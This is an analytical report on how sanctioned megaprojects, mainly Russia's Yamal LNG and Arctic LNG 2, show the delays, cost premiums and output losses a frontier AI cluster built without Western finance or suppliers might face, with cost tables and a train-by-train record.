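# Sanctioned megaprojects as precedents for building frontier AI compute without Western finance

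## What sanctions remove from a large project and what an AI cluster needs

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions that a government places on dealings with another state, or with particular companies, ships and people, to change their behaviour or limit what they can do. The United States and its allies have applied them to Iran for most of the time since 1979 and to Russia since 2014, and expanded those on Russia greatly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China faces a narrower set, aimed mainly at advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. All three states have kept building large industrial projects under sanctions. Some of these projects work today, some run far below their planned capacity, and a few never opened. Arctic LNG 2, for example, is a Russian plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it is liquid so that ships can carry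 it. The project lost foreign contractors, ships and lenders during construction but still produced gas.

The largest AI facilities have now reached the same scale. A frontier cluster is a set of connected accelerators, chips for training and running AI models, large enough to train models that compete with the most capable ones of the day. The biggest sites of 2026 draw about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a million American homes, and cost roughly $40 billion per gigawatt to build. An operator cut off from Western banks, insurers and suppliers, whether a sanctioned state or a private body outside regulation, would face many of the same problems as Russian gas companies and Iranian engineers. No operator under sanctions as heavy as theirs appears to have built such a cluster, so the older projects are the main evidence on how late one would be, how much extra it would cost and how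 much of it would work.

### How companies assemble a multibillion-dollar project

A company planning a $20 billion gas plant usually sets up a separate project company and sells shares in it to equity partners. These are mostly other energy firms, which also bring expertise or access to a market. Their money might cover a third of the cost. Banks lend most of the rest as project finance, which means the plant's future income repays the loan and the lenders have little claim on the partners' other assets.

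Lenders in that position want assurance, before construction starts, that the plant will work and that someone will buy what it makes. Long-term buyers provide the assurance about sales by signing purchase contracts, often for fifteen or twenty years in the gas trade. The assurance that the plant will work comes from a licensed design, which a specialist firm has already proved elsewhere and backs with a performance guarantee, and from an experienced contractor who accepts penalties for finishing late.

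Governments take part too, because they want their own manufacturers to win the orders. An export-credit agency, such as Italy's SACE or Japan's NEXI, promises to repay the bank if the foreign borrower defaults, provided the borrower spends much of the loan on equipment from the agency's country. Banks often won't make a long loan to a risky country without this guarantee. Insurers cover fires and accidents during construction, cargo at sea, injuries to outsiders and sometimes the income lost when a plant opens late. No single insurer can carry a risk of this size, so each passes most of it to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A few firms in Munich, Zurich, London and Bermuda dominate reinsurance.

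A large project's financing, insurance and contracting depend on one another. Banks release money in stages and stop if the insurance lapses, insurers want a contractor they know, and contractors want proof that the funds exist. Sanctions on just one of these parties can therefore stop all of them.

AI clusters have had simpler finance. The big American technology companies paid for theirs largely out of earnings, although that is changing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research briefs, reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Outside money is filling the gap. *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, reported that the chipmaker had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories and set up a platform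 with Blackstone, BlackRock and others to raise more than $500 billion. Lenders to a cluster also have less time to recover their money than lenders to a gas plant, because companies write off servers over roughly four to six years.

### What sanctions and export controls take away

Primary sanctions bind the sanctioning state's own citizens, companies and banks, and transactions that pass through its territory or currency. American sanctions reach many foreign transactions because most dollar payments between foreign banks clear through the United States. The heaviest sanctions freeze a target's assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, while milder ones forbid only certain loans or services. *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime* (Milov, 2025) reports that Washington had imposed 6,433 sanctions on Russian people and entities by January 2025, about a third of all those in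 force against Russia worldwide. Primary sanctions deprive a large project of Western equity partners, dollar loans, export-credit guarantees, specialist contractors and most reinsurance.

Secondary sanctions remove potential replacements for Western lenders and suppliers by threatening to penalize foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, even where their own law allows the deal. A Chinese bank that lends to a Russian plant can lose its access to dollars without breaking any Chinese rule. Milov reports that leading Chinese banks and companies often refuse sanctioned Russian clients, which leads to expensive, roundabout payment schemes. He also finds that China cut its direct investment in Russia, partly because it feared these penalties and partly because the Russian economy looked unattractive. Milov is a Russian opposition politician writing for a foundation that wants tighter sanctions,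 so his conclusion that sanctions are working deserves some caution. His report that Chinese banks are reluctant is less open to that doubt, because neither his allies nor his opponents have much reason to invent it.

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or users. They apply to the item regardless of who pays for it, and American controls also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. They cut a project off from licensed designs, turbines and chips, and later from spare parts and software updates.

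The weak point of sanctions is resale, in which an intermediary company buys goods in one country and passes them to a buyer who could not have bought them directly. Intermediaries can keep a trade going for years. By Milov's count, more than 200,000 shipments of restricted microelectronics reached Russia between 2022 and early 2024. That figure is less relevant to AI than it seems, because a missile needs a handful of cheap, common chips, while a gigawatt cluster needs about a quarter of a million of the newest and most closely watched ones.

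Banks and insurers often leave before any law obliges them to, mostly because the possible losses outweigh the income. A bank earns a margin of perhaps one or two per cent on a loan, but it risks a penalty like the one the French bank BNP Paribas accepted in 2014, when it agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving money on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. The loan also runs for fifteen years, so the bank has to guess what the law will forbid in year ten. Insurers face the same problem through their reinsurers. If the reinsurer withdraws, the insurer is left with more risk than it can bear. Many policies also contain a clause that suspends cover once payment would breach sanctions.

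The Russian evidence on early exits is mixed. Milov writes that of roughly 800 American companies active in Russia before the 2022 invasion, about 100 had fully left by mid-2025, some of them voluntarily and for ethical reasons. Makers of cigarettes, snacks and soap mostly stayed. Most of the financial and technology companies left, though the oilfield-services firm SLB remained. The companies that a large project depends on therefore seem to leave sooner.

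What a project has left under sanctions depends on who is building it. A state can replace lenders with its own budget and promise to cover losses itself, but this is expensive. The liquid part of Russia's National Wealth Fund, its main reserve for such purposes, fell from $116.5 billion in February 2022 to just under $53 billion in July 2025, and a single gigawatt cluster would have used about three-quarters of what was left. Borrowing at home was also expensive because the central bank's rate was 20%. Repaying a five-year loan takes about 24 cents a year for each dollar borrowed at 6% interest and 33 cents at 20%, although Russian inflation of 9 to 10% would have offset part of that difference.

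A private body has no treasury, no central bank and no diplomats to pressure a foreign supplier. Its one advantage is that it may not be on any government's sanctions list yet. Until it is listed, it can borrow, buy insurance and place orders under an ordinary company name, restricted only by export controls.

### What goes into a gigawatt cluster

The brokerage Bernstein provides the most detailed recent cost breakdown, in October 2026 estimates reported in *海外研选* (2026), the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's digest of foreign research. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips. The highest estimate is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which comes in racks of 72 accelerators at about $7.5 million a rack. A gigawatt supports 3,557 of these racks, or about 256,000 accelerators. Multiplying Bernstein's prices for the contents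 of a rack by 3,557 and adding its figures for everything outside the racks gives the following split.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $14.1bn | 36% | Very few |
| Memory and storage | $6.4bn | 16% | Very few for the fastest memory |
| Networking | $4.2bn | 11% | Few for switch chips, many for cables and optics |
| Other rack parts (processors, in-rack power and cooling) | $2.1bn | 5% | Mixed |
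| Land and building | $4.5bn | 11% | Local |
| Power equipment | $3.2bn | 8% | Many, with long queues |
| Cooling plant | $1.8bn | 5% | Many |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | $3.2bn | 8% | Many |

About two-thirds of the money goes on computing hardware, which has few suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and a few companies with in-house designs supply the leading accelerators, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to prioritise tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow.

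Even lawful buyers have to wait for chips. Nvidia's chief executive told investors in August 2026 that the whole supply chain was running at full capacity and that demand far exceeded what the company could deliver, as 鲍 reports. Under those conditions, a chipmaker has little reason to risk selling to a doubtful customer.

The rest of the site is easier to buy, but buyers face long waits for power transformers, which step grid voltage down, and switchgear, the heavy switches that isolate a fault. CMiC, a construction software vendor, cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, with some orders taking four or five years. That is longer than the building usually takes to construct. China makes more transformers than any other country, so a buyer on good terms with Beijing could order them there. Construction is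 also cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre, without the computers, costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States.

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, assumes in its cost model that a data centre takes all its electricity from the grid, and says that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive. An operator without a strong grid would want gas turbines, and three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) supply most of the large ones.

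Software and staff make up very little of the budget. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, which reports on an earlier Bernstein study, gives a staff of eight to ten for even the largest data centres, but this number must leave out guards, contractors and the engineers who run the training from elsewhere. The low cost of software and staff understates their importance. Accelerators depend on their maker's drivers, code libraries and replacement parts, and a buyer who obtained the chips through an intermediary has no warranty.

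All these totals are uncertain. In late 2025 Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's previous generation, while Nvidia estimated $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's estimate for Vera Rubin had reached $47 billion by June 2026, then fell to $39.5 billion four months later. Most of the drop came from lower estimated rack costs, after Bernstein lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage.

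The estimates differ partly because "gigawatt" can mean the power for the servers alone or for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, since cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. Bernstein counts the whole facility's power. Nvidia's August 2026 claim of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin exceeds Bernstein's price for the entire site. Counting only the power that reaches the racks would raise Bernstein's hardware figure from $27 billion to about $34 billion, still short of Nvidia's $40 billion. Nvidia also has an interest in the larger number.

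### Three measures and an ordinary baseline

A gas plant, a reactor and a cluster can be compared on three measures. Delay is how much later a project produces its first output than was planned before sanctions. The price premium is the percentage by which a sanctioned buyer pays more than others for the same good, so a premium of 100% means paying double. Output share is a project's output as a percentage of its design capacity. The natural unit for a cluster's output is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed as the cluster's accelerators. A site designed for a million H100-equivalents with 600,000 running has an output share of 60%.

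Delay reduces the value of an AI cluster more than that of a gas plant. Gas sells for much the same price whether the plant opens in 2024 or 2026, but a frontier cluster has to match whatever rivals are running when it opens. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a cluster designed to match the record on its planned opening date would have a quarter of the record capacity if it opened fourteen months late.

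A price premium, which is how much more one buyer pays than another for the same good, is also different from a cost overrun, which is how far a project's final bill exceeds its budget. A 50% premium on parts that make up two-thirds of the budget adds a third to the bill, before any waste or rework.

Large projects run late and over budget even without sanctions. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has collected data on them for three decades. His overview *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects exceed their budgets and that overruns of up to 50% after inflation are common. Benefit shortfalls of the same size are almost as common, so a sanctioned plant running at 80% of capacity may not be unusual. The database had grown to more than 16,000 projects, 8.5% of which met both budget and schedule, by the time of his 2023 book with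 Dan Gardner, which Friedemann quotes at length in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

Average overruns across everything from museums to reactors are of little use for a particular project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) give separate figures by project type in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a troubled dam. They measure cost and schedule overruns from the decision to build, adjust costs for inflation, and measure schedules up to the point when the project starts to earn revenue. An annex published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission adds figures for pressurised-water reactors, the type at Bushehr in Iran and Akkuyu in Turkey.

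| Project type | Sample | Mean cost overrun | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, all types | 191 | 122% | 65% |
| Pressurised-water reactors | 128 (cost), 121 (schedule) | 95% | 61% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 96% | 42% |
| Oil, gas and coal power stations | 124 | 31% | 36% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 531 | 17% | No figure |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 8% |
| Solar power | 39 | 1% | 0% |

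The row for mining, oil and gas is misleading for Russia and Iran because 458 of its 531 projects are Canadian, and those overran by only 13% on average. The 73 projects elsewhere overran by 44%, which is the better benchmark for a gas plant in the Arctic or the Persian Gulf. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had too few cases outside Canada to give a schedule figure, so any estimate of how late an LNG plant would have been without sanctions has to use figures from similar projects, such as power stations.

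A few very large overruns also raise the means. The median reactor in the British annex ran 47% over budget, half the mean. The worst dam in the Muskrat Falls data, Višegrad in Bosnia, had an overrun of 5,142%. It dates from 1980 to 1995, a period that includes a war and international sanctions on Yugoslavia, so the baseline does not fully exclude the effects of sanctions. The baseline also omits unfinished projects, which makes ordinary builders look better in comparison with the sanctioned cases, some of which were abandoned.

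Suppose a state plans to build a gas-fired power station in five years, comes under sanctions, and starts the station up two years late. Such stations overrun their schedules by 36% on average, or 1.8 years on a five-year plan, so only about 0.2 years of the delay could be attributed to sanctions. If a solar farm were two years late, nearly all of the delay would be beyond the average for solar farms.

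A data centre probably belongs nearer the solar end. Flyvbjerg and Budzier find that projects do best when they are fast and modular, and a cluster consists of thousands of identical racks in repeated halls. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and the sites Epoch AI tracks took, or were expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt.

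AI data centres do run late, however. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (April 2026) did not attribute the delays to sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that another group, using satellite images, expected delays at about 40% of American sites, with major projects more than three months late. Neither figure is an average overrun of the kind Flyvbjerg calculates, and gigawatt sites are too new to provide a proper sample. On this evidence, clusters ordinarily run months late, so sanctions would account for most of the delay if a sanctioned cluster opened two or three years late.

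## Arctic LNG 2: building the plant

Arctic LNG 2 is on the Gydan Peninsula in northern Siberia, about 70 kilometres across the Ob Bay from an older plant, Yamal LNG. Novatek, a private Russian gas producer, leads both projects. Yamal LNG lost access to long-term Western loans under sanctions in 2014, early in its construction, but could still buy Western equipment. Arctic LNG 2 lost access to the equipment as well in 2022, when it was a little over half built. Yamal LNG is a useful control case because it has the same company, region and product but lost only the finance.

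### Yamal LNG and its Chinese loans

In December 2013, Yamal LNG's owners decided to build three trains, which are complete production lines for turning gas into liquid, each with a capacity of 5.5 million tonnes a year. In July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea, the U.S. Treasury prohibited Americans from dealing in new Novatek debt that ran for longer than 90 days, though it did not freeze the company's property. Loans that short are no use for a plant that takes four years to build. The project's French financial adviser, Société Générale, left in 2014, along with two international law firms. AidData's *China Eximbank provides EUR 4.279 billion loan*, a record from an American research lab that tracks Chinese lending abroad, reports that Novatek then looked to Russian and Chinese lenders and reworked the financing around euros, roubles and renminbi to keep as much of it as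 possible out of dollars.

Raising the money took nearly two years. The project stalled in 2015, and the Russian government put in 150 billion roubles (about €2.1 billion) from the National Wealth Fund. In April 2016 two state-owned Chinese banks, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, agreed to lend €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan for fifteen years, worth about $12 billion in total. The Russian banks Sberbank and Gazprombank lent another $4.1 billion. The Chinese banks supplied about two-thirds of a loan package that AidData puts at $18.4 billion.

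Chinese investors also took nearly 30% of the shares. The state oil company CNPC had agreed to buy 20% in 2013, before the sanctions. The Silk Road Fund, a Chinese state investment fund, later paid Novatek €1.09 billion for 9.9% and lent the project €730 million.

Construction of Yamal LNG was already 65% complete when the two Chinese banks signed, so the owners and the Russian state must have paid for most of the work by then. The project's future was in doubt until the Chinese loans arrived, according to MarineLink's *Yamal LNG Project Received €780 Mln in Chinese Loans in July* (2016). A private body could not have drawn on a state wealth fund, as the project did in 2015.

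The Chinese loans were affordable. Natural Gas World's *Yamal LNG Completes External Financing* gives the interest as 3.3 percentage points above the standard interbank rate during construction and 3.55 points afterwards. The European interbank rate was slightly below zero at the time, so the euro loans started at about 3.2%. The loans also carried a 2% management fee. Nobody knows what Western banks would have charged without sanctions, but each extra percentage point on $12 billion adds $120 million a year, less than half a per cent of what the plant cost to build.

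Technip of France and JGC of Japan were Yamal LNG's main engineering contractors throughout. Total, the French oil company that owned 20% of the project, announced the first cargo in December 2017 and described the plant as on time and on budget, at a development cost of $27 billion (*Yamal LNG project begins gas exports*, 2017). The third train followed in late 2018, a year early and still within budget according to Total's *Yamal LNG Starts Up Train 3 Twelve Months Ahead of Schedule* (2018), and brought the plant to its full 16.5 million tonnes a year. Yamal LNG therefore had zero delay and an output share of 100%.

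Total was praising its own project, and the cost is less certain than the dates. AidData puts the cost at about $36 billion, $9 billion more than Total did, but may be including items that Total left out, such as interest or parts of the port and airport. Even if the whole difference were an overrun, it would be 33%, below the 44% average that Flyvbjerg and Budzier found for mining, oil and gas projects outside Canada.

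Yamal LNG had advantages that a project under today's sanctions would lack. Washington had restricted Novatek's borrowing and little else, so a Chinese bank could lend without much fear of losing its own access to dollars. Some Western money also stayed in. Poten & Partners, a gas and shipping consultancy that AidData quotes, lists Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, Austria's Raiffeisen and the German and Swedish export-credit agencies among the smaller sources. *Russia's Yamal LNG circumvents sanctions with $12B in Chinese loans* (Gas Processing News, 2016) reported that buyers had signed for about 95% of the output before the plant opened. The rouble also lost about half its value between mid-2014 and early 2016, which made Russian labour cheaper in dollars. Still, losing long-term Western loans did not delay the plant, and there is little sign that it raised the cost.

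### The original plan for Arctic LNG 2

Novatek meant its second plant to be larger and much cheaper than its first, Yamal LNG. Novatek's *Final Investment Decision Made on Arctic LNG 2 project* (2019) announced three trains of 6.6 million tonnes a year each, 19.8 million in all, for $21.3 billion. That is about $1,080 per tonne of annual capacity, a third less than the $1,640 that Total's figures give for Yamal LNG. Train 1 was due to start in 2023, Train 2 in 2024 and Train 3 in 2026.

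At the peak of construction, more than 30,000 people worked at Yamal LNG's remote site. For Arctic LNG 2, Novatek planned to use a new method. It would build each train on a giant concrete platform at Belokamenka, a yard near Murmansk, then tow the finished platform to Gydan and set it on the seabed. Much of the equipment on top would arrive at Belokamenka by sea as modules, which are large prefabricated parts, from other yards, many of them Chinese. Train 1 needed 14 modules from contractors' yards, and the first two weighed about 9,000 tonnes each.

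In other respects the project followed the usual pattern for a large gas plant. Novatek kept 60% and sold four 10% stakes, to Total, the Chinese state oil companies CNPC and CNOOC, and a Japanese consortium of the trading house Mitsui and the state agency JOGMEC. Each partner agreed in advance to buy a share of the gas in proportion to its stake. TechnipFMC, Saipem of Italy and the Russian firm NIPIGAS won the main contract. By September 2019 the project had ordered more than 90% of the equipment with the longest delivery times, including gas turbines, compressors and the heat exchangers that chill the gas.

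Western-aligned lenders had also come back. On 30 November 2021, twelve weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the project company signed loan agreements worth €9.5 billion, for terms of up to 15 years. AidData's *China Eximbank and CDB provide EUR 2.5 billion of debt financing* puts the Chinese banks' share at €2.5 billion, about a quarter of the total, compared with two-thirds for Yamal LNG. The financial magazine The Asset reported that Russian banks had agreed to provide €4.5 billion and lenders from OECD countries €2.5 billion, some of it with cover from export-credit agencies. The largest OECD lender was the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, which committed up to €1.71 billion, according to its *Project Financing for Arctic LNG 2 Project in Gydan Peninsula, Russia* (2021).

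### The loss of contractors, turbines and partners

In the spring of 2022 the European Union banned supplying Russia with equipment and technology for liquefying gas. The head of Technip Energies, which had taken over TechnipFMC's part of the contract, warned in April that finishing the job would be "maybe even highly complicated". Work on Train 3 stopped on 29 April and work on Train 2 on 27 May, AidData reports, and foreign workers had to leave their sites by the end of May. Chinese yards also stopped work, although no Chinese law required it. They resumed on Novatek's orders in January 2023, after about eight months.

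Train 1 was completed despite the sanctions because it was already so far along. It was about 69% complete by September 2021, when the project as a whole was at 52%, and enough of its foreign machinery had evidently reached Russia before the ban. LNG Prime's *Novatek sends second Arctic 2 LNG GBS to Gydan* reports that the platform left Belokamenka in July 2023 and that Novatek installed it at Gydan in August. It weighed 640,000 tonnes, which Novatek called the heaviest object the LNG industry had ever moved. The trade newspaper Upstream reported that crews had tested most of its units before the tow and that the supporting works on shore were 99% complete. Train 1 reportedly produced its first LNG in December 2023, within the year Novatek had promised, but S&P Global says that sanctions delayed the start-up of the first two trains.

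The United States imposed sanctions on the whole project in November 2023. The plant's first train was already in place by then, so the sanctions mainly affected tankers and buyers. They also made the foreign partners' position much harder.

TotalEnergies, formerly Total, wrote off $4.1 billion on the project in 2022. In 2023 it declared force majeure, invoking a contract term that excuses a party when outside events prevent it from performing. Novatek approached the company about taking over its stake soon after the American sanctions, according to remarks by its chief executive that Euronext carried in July 2026. The transfer took almost three years and needed President Putin's approval, as Energy News Africa's *Russian President Putin Approves TotalEnergies Exit From Arctic LNG 2 Project* reported. TotalEnergies confirmed in August 2026 that its 10% stake had gone to a Novatek subsidiary.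 It says it never received any revenue from the project. Mitsui recorded a $162 million loss in 2022, tied to its loans and guarantees.

TotalEnergies kept its claim to about $1.3 billion in shareholder loans to the project, though it can collect only if sanctions allow. If the other owners lent in proportion to their stakes, shareholder loans would total about $13 billion, or roughly 60% of the original budget. This estimate is rough, because the $1.3 billion may include unpaid interest and the other owners may not have lent proportionally. But it suggests that the owners' money had paid for much of the plant, as it had at Yamal LNG before the Chinese banks signed. The bank loans for Arctic LNG 2 were signed only twelve weeks before the invasion, so they can't have paid for much of the earlier work. An operator that expects sanctions has a reason to raise money from its owners early, since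 they can't easily take back what has already been spent.

### Redesigning Train 2 around Chinese turbines

The loss of Western equipment caused the most engineering work on Train 2. A liquefaction plant is in effect a huge refrigerator. Compressors squeeze a refrigerant, which then expands, cools sharply and draws heat out of the natural gas until it liquefies at about −160°C. In the original design, gas turbines from the American company Baker Hughes were to drive the compressors directly. Baker Hughes pulled out after the invasion, and Novatek had to redesign the train to use Chinese turbines, as gCaptain's *Heavy Lift Vessel Delivers Sanctioned LNG Technology to Russian Arctic* explains.

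Novatek used electric motors to drive the compressors, rather than putting the Chinese turbines where the American ones would have gone, and ordered a separate onshore power station beside the platform to supply the motors. The station has 20 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 482 megawatts, according to project documents cited in *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia* (Humpert, 2026). Malte Humpert covers Arctic shipping for the maritime news site gCaptain, and much of what outsiders know about the modules comes from his use of satellite images and ship-tracking data. The turbines average only 24 megawatts each, but their small size matters less with electric drive because a motor can draw on the output of many turbines at once.

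The change also required new equipment on the platform. A yard in Penglai, in north-eastern China, built a 14,000-ton module to hold the electrical components for the motors. The ship carrying it to Murmansk in early 2024 went around the Cape of Good Hope, a voyage of 16,000 nautical miles. Once the module arrived, Novatek could finish the platform, which left Belokamenka on 26 July 2024.

The power station may be the part of the project most relevant to an AI cluster. It is off the grid, uses no Western turbines, and at full size could supply almost half the power for a gigawatt site. The train first ran on half the station in May 2025, about three years after Baker Hughes withdrew in 2022, and the second half was still on its way in September 2026. A cluster needs steady power just as a compressor does, so an operator that could not buy large turbines or get a grid connection might face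 a similar wait.

### The power modules and the Wison yard

Wison New Energies, a private Chinese engineering company, built the power station as four modules at its yard in Zhoushan, near Shanghai. The first two sailed for the Arctic in September 2024 on a five-week voyage. The two ships carrying them crossed more than 1,500 nautical miles of partly ice-covered sea, at times making only one or two knots, and one had no ice classification, according to gCaptain's *Chinese Power Plant Arrives at Sanctioned Russian Arctic LNG Project*. A Russian nuclear icebreaker escorted them for around 750 nautical miles. gCaptain's *U.S. Sanctions Fail to Stop Chinese Power Plant Delivery* says the ships unloaded modules of 5,000 to 7,000 tons next to Train 2. The modules were ashore by November, and Train 2 produced its first LNG the following May, while Train 1 sat idle with its storage tanks full.

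The United States had sanctioned the project ten months before the ships left, but it did not stop the shipment. gCaptain's *Final Chinese Module Arrives at Russian Arctic LNG 2 Plant* reported that this surprised industry insiders. A new round of American sanctions that autumn did not include Wison, and the State Department seemed by then to be concentrating on the tankers that would carry the gas. The department sanctioned the Zhoushan yard on 10 January 2025, two months after the delivery, and accused it of moving modules through a series of intermediary ports and ships.

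The penalty prompted Wison to sell the yard. The buyer, in February 2025, was reportedly a company owned by the Nantong city government, according to High North News, a Norwegian newspaper on Arctic affairs. The new owner renamed the yard, but the other two power modules stayed where they were. Each train has two parallel production strings. With half its power station missing, Train 2 could run only one, which limited its capacity to about 3.3 million tonnes a year.

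The modules began to move again in April 2026, when a Chinese cargo ship took them from Zhoushan to Zhangjiagang, another port in eastern China. Two heavy-lift ships already under American sanctions, *Glory* and *Bright*, loaded them between 6 and 10 September and headed north, two years after the first pair had left. It is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to the sanctions on the yard, because Novatek was also struggling to find tankers for the gas it could already make. If the modules were ready in 2025, the plant lost at least one summer season on the Northern Sea Route, the direct passage along Russia's Arctic coast.

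The modules appear to have arrived. *Russia Takes Control of Two Chinese Heavy-Lift Ships* (Humpert, 2026) reports that the ships turned off their tracking signals in the Pacific in mid-September and kept them off while delivering the modules to the plant's terminal. A satellite image showed *Glory* in the Chukchi Sea, north of the Bering Strait, on 23 September. No independent source has yet confirmed the unloading. *Chinese Modules and Russia's Arctic Gas Project* (Teige) notes that the Norwegian environmental group Bellona could not confirm it in an earlier review, so the claim rests on gCaptain. No one has reported that the modules are connected and running. The first pair took about six months from delivery to first LNG, so the second string might start in the spring of 2027 if installation goes equally well.

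Both ships later reappeared near Murmansk with a Russian flag and a Russian owner, Eco Shipping. Bellona had found the ships under the Russian flag by 24 August, before they loaded the modules. The terms of the sale are secret. A Russian owner that does no business in dollars has much less to lose from American sanctions than a Chinese shipping company. The Nantong purchase may have had a similar purpose, although no evidence shows that Beijing arranged either deal.

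This cargo is so large that it should be treated as a limited guide to chips. Only a few specialised ships can carry a module of several thousand tonnes, and anyone with satellite images can watch it being loaded. The 3,557 racks in a gigawatt cluster, at about 1.5 tonnes each, would weigh about as much as one power module and would fit in ordinary shipping containers. Chips are therefore much easier to hide on the way to a buyer, though they are much harder than a 24-megawatt turbine to replace with a Chinese equivalent.

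### Train 3

Train 3 was the least advanced in 2022 and has produced nothing. By autumn 2024 work at Belokamenka had largely stopped as contractors left, according to AlCircle's *China-made modules revive Arctic LNG 2 construction*. Novatek was then reportedly rehiring workers and planning to resume assembly in January 2025, but assembly does not seem to have resumed on any scale.

Modules for the train left China in 2024 but turned back. Another attempt succeeded in 2026. Two pipe-rack modules, which hold the pipes that connect the other parts of the train, left eastern China in the spring and reached the Murmansk area in July after almost three months at sea. The Barents Observer noted that the ships gave their destination as Kirkenes, a Norwegian port near the Russian border.

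The yard stayed idle after the two modules arrived. Satellite images from before and after the delivery showed that the giant cranes over the unfinished concrete platform had not moved, and the platform did not look ready to take any modules (Humpert, 2026, *Arctic LNG 2 Train 3 Modules Offloaded at Novatek Yard*). Analysts who studied sharper images for High North News' *Satellite Imagery Sheds New Light on China-Built Module Delivery* thought that the two LNG storage tanks inside the platform were largely complete but the ballast tanks beside them were not. The two modules are the first of 14 that Train 3 needs. At least seven more are in China, some finished and some abandoned partway through construction, which leaves up to five unaccounted for.

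Novatek may not want Train 3 yet, because it has trouble shipping what the first two trains can make and a third would only add to the surplus. Satellite images can show that a yard is idle, but not whether the owner lacks parts, money or a reason to continue. All three probably contributed to Train 3's delay, so the time needed to replace Western equipment probably accounts for only part of it.

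### Delay, output and cost by train

The three trains were almost a natural experiment because they shared an owner, a site and an original design, and differed mainly in how far along they were when the sanctions arrived.

| Train | Planned start | First LNG | Delay | Capacity available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamal LNG, whole plant | 2017 | December 2017 | None | 100% |
| Arctic LNG 2, Train 1 | 2023 | December 2023 (reported) | Little or none | 100% |
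| Arctic LNG 2, Train 2 | 2024 | May 2025 | 5 to 16 months | About 50% until the last two power modules are running |
| Arctic LNG 2, Train 3 | 2026 | None | Probably two years or more | 0% |

The figure for Train 2 is a range because Novatek's plan named only a year. The estimate for Train 3 is based on Train 2, which produced its first LNG a little over a year after its last module reached Murmansk. At the same pace, Train 3 would produce its first LNG in the second half of 2028 if its remaining modules reached the yard in the summer of 2027. There is no visible sign at the yard that Novatek is working to such a schedule.

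The last column gives the most that each train could produce with the equipment it has. Together the three trains can make about 9.9 million tonnes a year, half of the plant's design capacity. The two new power modules would raise that to 13.2 million tonnes, or 67%. Actual production has been lower much of the time because the gas has been hard to sell.

Sanctions may not explain all of Train 2's delay. The nearest baseline is the 36% average schedule overrun for fossil-fuel power stations. Train 2 was due to start in mid-2024, a little under five years after the decision to build, so an average overrun would have put its first LNG in early 2026. It started well before that, but sanctions probably still delayed it. They stopped work for eight months in 2022, and Novatek had just finished Yamal LNG's last train a year early. It is likely that Novatek would have beaten the average again without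 sanctions, and that the stoppage and redesign used up most of that advantage. The baseline also doesn't explain the loss of half of Train 2's capacity, which was caused by the missing power modules.

The extra cost is the least documented part of the record. No reliable public figure exists for what any of the three trains has cost, and the $21.3 billion budget dates from 2019, before the redesign. The partners' write-downs measure what the investors expected to lose, not what Novatek spent. A rough guess is possible for Train 2's power station. Gas-turbine stations ordinarily cost very roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, so this one would have cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion at normal prices, or 7% to 14% of one train's share (a third) of the original budget. Novatek saved something by not paying for the Baker Hughes turbines, but it also had to pay for motors, new engineering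 and very long voyages, and the Chinese suppliers could probably charge more than normal prices because Novatek had no alternative suppliers.

The missing capacity probably matters more than any of these items. If Novatek had spent its original budget, the half of the plant that can run today would have cost about $2,150 per tonne of annual capacity, twice the planned cost. With both strings of Train 2 running, the figure would fall to about $1,610, close to what Yamal LNG cost. Any unspent part of Train 3's budget would make the true figures lower, while any extra costs for the rest of the plant from the redesign and stoppages would make them higher.

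## Arctic LNG 2: shipping and selling the gas

Train 1 made its first LNG in December 2023, but Novatek did not deliver a cargo to a customer until 28 August 2025, twenty months later. The plant could run for part of that time, but Novatek was short of ships that could get through the ice and had no buyer willing to risk American penalties.

### The missing icebreaking tankers

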